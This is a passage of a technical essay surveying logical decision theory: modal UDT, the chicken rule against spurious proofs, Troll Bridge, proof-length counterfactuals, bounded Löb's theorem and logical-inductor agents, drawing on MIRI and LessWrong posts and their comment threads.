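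An agent that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and checks action 1 first, gets the $10. At level 1 it has no lower level to consider, so it takes action 1 at both level 0 and level 1. Because it takes action 1 at level 0, it avoids the penalty at level 1 and every later level. But if we change the problem so that the penalty applies when this stronger system disproves action 1, the agent takes action 2 again.

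The extra axiom also helps only if the agent searches in the right order. Suppose the agent uses PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ and checks action 2 first. It takes action 2 at levels 0 to n, takes action 1 at level n + 1 and gets nothing, and takes action 2 from then on, so it gets $5 however large n is.

Fallenstein's optimality theorem shows that some n is enough, but only for provably extensional problems. This problem is extensional, meaning that all agents that take the same action get the same payoff, but PA can't prove that it is. For example, one agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 only if PA is consistent. Both take action 1 at level 1, but the first gets $10 there and the second gets nothing, because it takes action 2 at level 0.

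### A test that gives no warning

The optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents. We can also ask what the *same* agent would have got by acting differently, which seems closer to what we want to know. Fallenstein discusses this question in *Third-person counterfactuals*. The question is third-person because someone else is judging the agent's choice, rather than the agent weighing its own options.

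The two comparisons give different results on evil problems. Another agent can do better on these problems, but the agent itself would have got the second-best outcome whatever it did, so it had nothing to regret.

Modal UDT's search doesn't always correctly answer the third-person question of what an agent should have done. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's entire program is "return Low". Suppose the search checks Med before High. PA proves that the agent doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the agent returns Med, the payoff is 3. The search therefore recommends Med.

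Fallenstein's definition rules this out with a second condition. Action i leads to outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. The definition gives no answer in two situations:

- PA disproves the action, as with High and Med in the example. No model of PA shows what the action would do.
- PA doesn't disprove the action but proves no outcome for it, because the outcome differs from one model to another.

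If every action leads to some outcome, Fallenstein calls the agent and the problem together "fully informative". Modal UDT then does as well as it could have done by the definition's standard, and the argument is much the same as in the optimality theorem. The same holds if some action provably leads to the top outcome on the agent's list, even when PA proves that the agent does not take other actions.

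Fallenstein admits that this result is rather trivial, but it is useful because we can use the definition to identify when not to expect a good decision. In the earlier problem where action 1 pays $10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves no payoff for action 1, so the definition gives no answer for it and we have no reason to trust the agent's choice.

The decision problem with the $5 and $10 payoffs passes this test. The agent takes action 1 at level 0 and action 2 at every other level, so PA disproves neither action. PA proves that action 1 pays nothing and that action 2 pays $5. The problem is fully informative, and action 2 is optimal under the definition. The definition requires only that the agent take action 1 in some model, regardless of why it does so.

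A commenter suggested letting the definition assume any true closed formula φ, so that an action leads to an outcome if φ provably makes it do so and doesn't rule the action out. This doesn't help here, because if φ holds at level 0, the only payoff it can give for action 1 is 0, and if φ fails there, it rules out action 1.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a closely related problem as a story. The post credits its results to Sam Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA:

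U = 10 : cross ∧ ¬□⊥

U = 0 : ¬cross

U = −10 : cross ∧ □⊥

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. PA-based modal UDT refuses to cross if it checks crossing first, because PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves "cross → U = −10", and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. (It always has a proof that staying yields 0, so it never searches further than that.)
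3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. It follows that PA also proves "cross → U = 10", and proves that this proof exists. This is the first thing the agent checks, so PA proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

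Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A reader correctly objected that the theorem isn't generally valid under an open assumption. The proof above avoids this problem by ordering the steps differently.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the chicken rule, which keeps PA from proving that the agent doesn't cross. But it does so by having the agent cross only if PA is inconsistent, which is exactly when the troll blows up the bridge.

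Demski objects to the agent's certainty about what would happen if it crossed. The agent should be unsure, but PA proves that the bridge would blow up. The agent also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing a bridge. Demski doesn't object to the agent's refusal to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that this bridge is safe.

One reader pointed out that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code. Changing the search order alone can change the result. If modal UDT checks staying first, it stays at level 0 and crosses at level 1, where □⊥ is false and the bridge holds. PA then proves that crossing yields 10, so the agent crosses and gets 10. Demski generally replies to such cases that a sensible agent shouldn't depend on these details, and that the troll can adapt to whatever counts as a dumb reason for that agent. Here the troll could blow up the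 bridge whenever PA proves that the agent does not cross. This is Fallenstein's problem with different payoffs, and PA-based modal UDT fails it whichever action it checks first.

Readers also disagreed about whether the reasoning is bad at all. One restated it in a way that sounds quite sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is safe, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski replied with a chess example. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The player therefore rejects a winning move, which looks bad only because the player has assumed bad play afterwards. Demski later conceded that past blunders can be good evidence of future ones, and that the proof-searching agent's reasoning might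 be closer to that reasonable inference than to the chess player's circular one.

A third reader thought the agent's implications were right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its proof system is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it shouldn't treat its own action as evidence that its proof system is inconsistent.

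Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, treats an action as evidence, judging it by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. The standard objection is a story in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it both makes the agent cross and sets off the troll.

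Every version of the problem in the post relies on some form of the chicken rule. Dropping the rule would let back in spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. One could respond that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents have to remain vulnerable to it.

### Proofs about things that go along with the action

Chris Leong, another LessWrong contributor, argues that spurious proofs can get around the chicken rule. In his variant of the five-and-ten problem, the agent pictures a number immediately before choosing it and at no other time. Brain scans show that the agent will picture 5. If it took the $10, it would also have to picture 10, which is a contradiction, so any payoff follows from its taking the $10. Leong says the rule can't prevent this because nobody has proved what the agent will choose, only what it will picture. He makes the same argument about a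 perfect predictor, with the prediction in place of the mental image.

The objection fails if the agent has a provability oracle. Suppose PA proves that the agent pictures 5, that it pictures 10 if it takes the $10, and that it doesn't picture both. Then PA also proves A ≠ 10. The oracle reports that this proof exists, even if nobody has written it down, and the agent takes the $10. PA would then have proved a false statement, which is impossible if PA is sound, so PA can't prove that the agent pictures 5.

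When PA proves that some fact would be different if the agent took a certain action, the chicken rule keeps PA from proving that fact. The agent that simulates its predictor can prove what is in the closed box only because PA doesn't prove that the contents would change with its choice.

Adding the result of the brain scan to the agent's axioms fails in the same way as adding the prediction that the agent one-boxes. The new system proves A ≠ 10, so under the chicken rule the agent takes the $10 and pictures 10, which makes the added axiom false.

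Leong may be right if the agent's search is limited. The agent might prove a spurious payoff for the $10 but stop before it proves A ≠ 10, for example because it spends less time looking for disproofs than for payoffs. A longer search for disproofs would help, since that proof is short once the agent has both the spurious payoff and the natural one.

Apart from this example, Leong objects more generally that the rule is a hack, because it avoids one particular contradiction without explaining how to construct the situation in which the agent takes the other bill. Fallenstein's problem supports this objection, since the rule works as intended there and the agent still gets the wrong answer.

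### Choosing the shorter proof

At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine rather than spurious consequence of supposing φ. Most participants found this hard to believe but couldn't at first find a counterexample, and they called it the "Trolljecture". The chicken rule ensures that an action has no disproof. The conjecture generalises this idea by requiring only that spurious proofs be long.

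Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a version of the Troll Bridge problem with no troll. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. It takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, so PA proves that action 1 pays 0 and does not prove that it pays anything else. Under the conjecture, 0 is therefore the genuine consequence of taking action 1.

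The same thing happens if the agent's search has a length limit of n. The proof that action 1 pays 0 is short, growing only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 pays 10, but Eisenstat's post shows that any such proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The longer proof works through the agent's computation to show that it takes action 2, so even the intuitively correct implication has a proof that works only because the agent doesn't take action 1.

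Eisenstat traces the mistake to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The step is logically valid, but it infers a cause from its effect. In causal reasoning, one cuts the links between an action and its causes before working out what follows from the action. Eisenstat knew of no good way to do this with logical statements.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revives the conjecture by changing the starting assumptions. It takes a stronger system, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and adds the false assumption that the agent takes a certain action. If the combination is inconsistent, every sentence has a proof, but some proofs are shorter than others. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ. The value assigned to φ is

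ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, then φ gets 0.99. In Eisenstat's problem, a payoff of 10 follows directly from U's code, "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". Deriving a payoff of 0 requires Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which takes longer, so the formula favours 10, as it should. A commenter noticed that this result depends on which facts are known at the start, because the longer proof becomes much easier to find if Gödel's theorem is already among them.

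The post also limits how definite the conclusions of such reasoning can be. If the shortest proof of a contradiction from the assumptions has length N, no sentence can get a value below 1/(N + 2) or above (N + 1)/(N + 2). A mathematician could therefore say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because refuting that assumption takes a very long proof, but hardly anything definite about what would follow if 1 + 1 = 3, which has a short refutation.

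Eisenstat found a counterexample to a stronger version of the revived conjecture, which assumes that PA is sound instead of merely consistent. Let X be a statement of arithmetic that has nothing to do with the agent and has no short proof or disproof. Action a gives utility 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, while action b gives utility 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof in PA that a gives utility 10, and it takes b because it finds no such proof.

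If PA is sound and the agent takes a, the agent must have found its proof, and the proof must be correct, so a pays 10. This argument is very short and works just as well if X is false. A proof that a pays 0 would have to disprove X, which presumably takes much longer. The formula therefore gives a payoff of 10 even when a would have paid nothing. Here the backwards step can make an action look better than it is, whereas it made one look worse in Troll Bridge. According to an update to the post, the revived conjecture fails.

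One commenter wasn't sure that backwards reasoning was always a mistake. Suppose two differently written programs decide what to do by checking the same mathematical fact. If one of them is the agent, it has to reason from its own cooperation back to that fact, then forward to the other program's action. Replacing the agent's code in U with a constant would avoid the backwards step but miss this connection, just as it misses disguised copies of the agent.

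*Counterfactual Induction* later constructed a system that uses proof length to assign values to statements about impossible situations. This required generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

### What "if I did a" means for this agent

The chicken rule keeps the supposition "the agent takes a" consistent with PA. But that supposition can hold in many models of PA, and the rule doesn't determine which ones matter. Modal UDT considers all of them, even if every one satisfies the statement "PA is inconsistent".

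This is harmless when PA can prove each action's payoff without assuming anything about why the agent takes it, as in Newcomb's problem and the original five-and-ten problem. Each action then has the same payoff in every model where the agent takes it. In Fallenstein's problem and Troll Bridge, what PA proves about the untaken action is really about what would make the agent take it.

Benson-Tilsen objects to spurious implications because they don't come from any relationship between U and the agents that take the action. In Fallenstein's problem, PA's implication does come from such a relationship, but the agents involved take the action because their proof system has failed. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that implications from A = a are the right way to formalise counterpossibles, and they aren't sure that any general method exists. People do seem able to reason about some counterpossibles.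 If someone proved that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some solutions are much harder to find than to check, it would still make sense to say that much of the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP.

In a comment under *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that any agent whose expectations always follow logical implication will refuse to cross. A solution would therefore have to let the agent expect 10 from crossing even if it could prove "cross → U = −10". *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent that follows logic only loosely might avoid the proof by luck, but making such an agent better at logic could make its decisions much worse.

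## Limited proof search and probabilistic beliefs

No real agent has a provability oracle. An ordinary program can only search through proofs for a limited time and then act. Because such a program halts, PA proves which action it returns, and so proves that it takes no other action. For each action not taken, PA therefore also has spurious proofs that the action would lead to any given payoff. The agent can't eliminate these proofs, but it can decide before its search reaches them.

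### The chicken rule with a finite search

Nesov worked out a finite version of the rule in March 2012. Suppose the agent goes through proofs in order of length, and the programmer knows that the intended proofs, which derive each payoff from U's code, have at most L symbols. Before choosing, the agent checks every proof up to some greater length M. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, the agent takes that action.

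Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, with L = 10,000, the intended proof of A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and a spurious proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0 each have at most 10,000 symbols. Since U can't return both numbers, the two proofs can be combined into a proof of A() ≠ 1. If the extra lines take 500 symbols, the combined proof has at most 20,500. An agent that applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to that length would find this one and one-box, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the spurious proof therefore can't exist, and M only has to be a little more than 2L to rule it out.

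PA's consistency is enough here. With an oracle, each further action needed a stronger assumption, because PA couldn't prove that the earlier checks fail. But PA can prove the result of any finite search, so if the guard made the agent return a, PA would prove both A() = a and A() ≠ a.

For the same reason, PA can prove that the guard never fires. A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* similarly pointed out that, for each n, the set theory ZF proves that it has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, and that the length of these proofs grows only polynomially with n. The agent's own system can also prove bounded facts of this kind about itself, but any proof of the agent's decision has to be longer than M, or the guard would have found it. The rule is less secure against self-modification than it was with an oracle, because an agent that reasons in PA, has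 plenty of time and deletes code that provably never runs would delete the guard.

Nesov acknowledged that having to know L was a drawback. A commenter added that M is part of the agent's code, so raising M can lengthen the proofs about the agent, including the intended ones. Nesov agreed that this was possible. L must therefore still be an upper bound on the length of the intended proofs after M has been chosen to fit it. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, because the intended proofs don't depend on how A works. But suppose the predictor runs a differently written copy of the agent, and the only way to prove that the two agree is to follow both searches step by step. Then the intended proof is longer than M for every M, so no guard is long enough.

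### Setting the guard after the search

Eleven days after Nesov's post, Slepnev published an agent that doesn't need to know L in advance:

1. Search for proofs of the form A() = a → U() = u until there is one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a disproof of any action, and take that action if one turns up.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

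Suppose action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, but step 1 finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably at least the length of U's source code. If L is 200 symbols, the guard covers proofs of up to 10^200 symbols. These surely include the natural proof that action 2 yields 10, and a proof, combining the two, that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent would then take action 2, contradicting that last proof, so a sound system can't contain the spurious proof. Nesov describes the agent as taking the first argument it comes across and then setting out to "actively defend it against any close competition".

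A reader asked why the guard had to be so long when L + 1 seemed to be enough. Nesov answered that two rival payoffs might then have proofs of lengths L and L + 10, which is too small a difference to justify calling the shorter proof more natural. Slepnev thought L + 1 should work in practice, and that the longer guard was mostly for reassurance and to make theorems about the agent easier to prove.

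The agent fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. Slepnev hadn't found an example when he wrote the post, but five days later, as cousin_it, he described how a long computation inside U can lengthen the intended proof without lengthening the spurious one. Defeating a guard of 10^200 symbols would require a computation longer than any physical computer could carry out, but the agent's own search would be even longer. If a guard is short enough for the agent to run, an ordinary long computation can defeat it.

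The argument that this agent succeeds also depends on how U is written, and may fail if we replace U with an equivalent program. Slepnev accepted this because two programs without inputs are equivalent whenever they return the same number, and he didn't want every such pair to count as the same decision problem. Problems where the right payoff has no proof at all are harder. In the problem from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, PA doesn't prove that action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, so the agent finds no proof to compete with the misleading one, however long the guard is.

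A long guard also makes the agent harder to predict. If PA had a proof of A() = 1 well within the guard's range, a slightly longer proof would show A() ≠ 2, and the guard would make the agent two-box. So no such proof exists, and a predictor that searches for one leaves the closed box empty. When a reader raised this, Slepnev replied that in his version of the puzzle about an agent that simulates its predictor, the predictor uses a stronger proof system, which can have short proofs of statements that the agent's system can prove only with long ones.

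The LessWrong post *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* later introduced the finite rule independently, crediting the idea to Rosser's trick, a refinement of Gödel's argument that also compares the lengths of proofs. Its agent uses a single search to look for both a proof of the payoff of an action s and a proof that it won't take s. If it finds the latter, it takes s. If PA is consistent and the shortest proof of a payoff for s has n symbols, then no proof that the agent won't take s is that short. This guarantee is weaker than Nesov's because it rules out such proofs only up to about n symbols, and one built from two conflicting payoffs can have about 2n. The post notes that one can extend this limit.

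The post also suggests, not very seriously, that people follow the rule. Someone deciding how to enjoy a park would have to jump into the lake if they concluded outright that they wouldn't. The post advises choosing a set of acceptable options first, which seems wise because the rule is harmless only to those who never draw false conclusions.

### Searching for lower bounds

Karl, who later found the problem with different search orders, proposed another agent in January 2012, in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*. His starting point was that an agent can't always compare payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers, because no general procedure decides whether two real numbers are equal. His agent therefore spends a fixed time t looking for proofs of the form

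A() = a → U() ≥ u,

where u is a fraction, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

In Newcomb's problem, a spurious proof that one-boxing yields at least 0 does no harm, because the agent keeps searching and finds the bound of 1,000,000. A spurious proof that two-boxing yields at least 2,000,000 would make the agent two-box, but the agent would then receive less than 2,000,000, so a sound system has no such proof. If t is long enough for the agent to find the bound of 1,000,000, it one-boxes.

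The chicken rule is implicit in this search. If the agent could disprove an action with some time to spare, it would also find enormous lower bounds for that action and take it. Slepnev's 2010 agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, works similarly because it takes the highest payoff it finds within its length limit. A reader proved in the comments that if the agent found two different payoffs for an action it doesn't take, it could derive a contradiction from taking that action, and from the contradiction a payoff higher than any other, so it would have taken the action after all. The agents that fail in the five-and-ten problem lack this protection because they stop at the first payoff they find.

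Karl's agent needs the time limit t because a lower bound never rules out a higher one, so the agent can't tell from the bounds it has proved whether it has searched enough. If t is too short, the agent can choose wrongly between actions with close payoffs. Suppose action 1 has payoff π and action 2 has payoff 3.14. To choose correctly, the agent needs to prove a lower bound such as 3.141 for action 1. If it has only proved a bound of 3.1 when time runs out, and has already proved the exact payoff of action 2, it takes action 2.

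A commenter suggested a more natural stopping point, where the agent also proves upper bounds and acts once the ranges for different actions no longer overlap. Karl pointed out that this brings the original problem back. If the system quickly proves A() ≠ 1, the agent can prove that one-boxing yields exactly 0 and two-boxing exactly 1,000. These ranges don't overlap, so it two-boxes, which makes A() ≠ 1 true. The commenter replied that an explicit chicken rule would prevent this. Upper bounds make the explicit rule necessary, since a spurious upper bound can make a good action look bad. Giving the lower-bound agent an oracle instead of a time limit doesn't work either, because PA then proves that the agent reports an error.

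Slepnev liked the idea, but he had turned to the oracle because of the limit. He wondered whether an agent could compare actions without naming any payoffs, by proving that two-boxing yields less than one-boxing, whatever one-boxing yields. He noted that this exact form doesn't seem to work.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

One might expect Löbian traps to disappear along with the oracle, since a limited search could stop before it reached the self-referential proof. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that they don't. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k. If the proof system proves

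□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

for all sufficiently large k, then it proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The number of digits matters because a proof that covers all large k becomes a proof about one particular k when we write that number in, and this adds few symbols.

We can apply this to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the $10 by default. Suppose it searches all proofs of up to k symbols, and let p(k) be the sentence "taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0". As before, finding a proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, so by the theorem, p(k) has a proof for every large enough k. The length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in k, so when k is large enough, the proof fits within the search limit and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

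The theorem also preserves the useful results. If two FairBots each search for a proof of at most k symbols that the other cooperates, both cooperate for all sufficiently large k, by the same argument. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing power does not cause these agents' strange behaviour, and he suspects that reasoning systems that don't use formal logic could behave the same way. He expects other results in provability logic to have bounded counterparts too. Commenting on the later version of the finite rule, Nesov noted that a bounded form of Löb's theorem lets one keep the modal approach, with no explicit chicken rule, when there is no oracle.

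### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

Limited agents are usually uncertain about mathematical facts they haven't had time to prove, but the simplest way of replacing proofs with probabilities can lead them to choose the worse action. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined an agent that assigns probabilities to the implications "if A() = a, then U() = u" and maximises expected utility. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. A misleading probability function might give 99% to "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and 99% to "A() = 2 → U() = 5". The agent then takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first because its "if" part is false. Penalising probability functions that favour false statements therefore wouldn't prevent this mistake.

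Conditional probability is a better measure, because it looks only at the cases in which the agent takes the action:

P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it takes action 1, and action 1 yields 1,000 in every case where it is taken, then the probability of getting 1,000 conditional on action 1 is 1. Demski gives a further argument for using conditional probabilities in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. If an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action differ from its conditional expectations, Demski can construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose.

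But if the agent is certain that it won't take action 1, the formula divides zero by zero. Benson-Tilsen calls this the probabilistic form of the spurious proof problem. An agent that knows enough about its own beliefs may be able to work out the expected utility of some actions and deduce from that which actions it won't take. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0.

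In a framework that Christiano developed with Yudkowsky and others, this rule may guarantee only an infinitesimal probability, one that is positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction. The framework lets a system hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the principle that if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. The system can therefore know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

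Let φ be the statement that the agent takes some action which only the rule would make it take, so that φ is true exactly when its probability is 0. If the probability were a positive number p, the system would be certain that it was above p/2, and so certain that the rule doesn't apply and that the agent doesn't take the action. The probability would then be 0, a contradiction. So the probability is 0, and for each positive fraction, the system is certain that the probability is below it. Yet the system assigns no probability to its being exactly 0, because that would imply φ, which has probability 0. The system therefore treats the probability of φ as an infinitesimal, but an agent that calculates with ordinary real numbers still has to divide by zero.

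### Logical inductors

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. We can picture it as a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices are the probabilities. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that the five-and-ten problem also arises with logical inductors. His agent faces the choice repeatedly and each time takes the bill with the higher conditional expected payoff.

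Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $10 bill, if taken, will pay almost nothing. It also bets, correctly, that the $5 bill will pay $5. No other trader can afford to move the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The bet about the $10 bill was conditional on the agent taking it, so it is void and the trader loses nothing. It can repeat the bets in the next round, and the agent never learns that the $10 bill is better.

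Garrabrant considers an analogue of the chicken rule called ε-exploration. If the market gives an action a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes it. The false bet then sometimes loses money, and the agent comes to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. The oracle agent's rule never fires if its proof system is sound, but ε-exploration has to fire sometimes. At ε = 1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions takes an action it considers worse about 100 times, and even one of these may be too many if the action is disastrous.

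Garrabrant thinks the bigger problem is that the agent can now take the same action either by choice or by exploring, and the consequences can differ. Suppose the agent gets the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 would get about $104 in a typical round. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change that probability, and taking the $10 always gets the agent $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and, with ε at 1%, gets about $11. The same happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't predict an exploratory defection, so the agent does better when it explores by defecting, and it learns to defect.

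A reader suggested making the agent merely *believe* that it might take each action, by adding traders who keep every probability above ε. Sam Eisenstat answered that the misleading trader still wouldn't lose any money, since its bets are void until the agent takes the action. Slepnev observed that agents with an oracle don't need an explicit chicken rule, so the first problem seemed to come from the approximation. Eisenstat agreed that giving probability 1 to whatever the inductor has already proved, and making the inductor respect propositional logic, would solve this particular example. But logical inductors are meant to handle problems in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience.

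Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a related attempt, in which each agent in a sequence learns how to get what it wants by computing what earlier agents did and what the traders predicted.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updatelessness. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows a random bit that a powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a bonus of up to $100, depending on how likely the predictor thinks the agent was to take the $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which gives $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. A logical inductor agent takes the $10 either way and misses the bonus, because on 0 there is no bonus to win and on 1 it is too late to affect what it would have done on 0. UDT normally avoids this by choosing a policy using the beliefs the agent held before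 it saw anything. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, whose earlier beliefs don't work like a Bayesian prior that the agent can go back to.

### A world that is not a modal formula

Slepnev came to see modal UDT as a local peak in the space of ideas, and about seven years after his oracle post he explained why people had moved on to logical inductors. He wrote that our world looks more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a simple local rule, than like a modal formula. A modal decision problem states each outcome as a formula about the agent's actions. An agent in a cellular automaton would be a pattern of cells, and nobody has written down how the outcomes depend on what that pattern does.

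A reader objected that one can build computers inside Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and could in principle scatter provability oracles across its grid. One agent might then try to fill the grid with gliders, which are small moving patterns, while another tried to fill it with honeycombs. Slepnev expected that neither agent could predict the other, so neither could prove enough about the consequences of its actions to choose one. He said modal UDT was "single player only" and that people should give up hoping that a theory of single agents would automatically yield game theory. The reader was more hopeful, because programs like FairBot cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. But cooperation has a clear meaning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the reader conceded that the two agents in the Game of Life would first have to agree on how to divide the grid.
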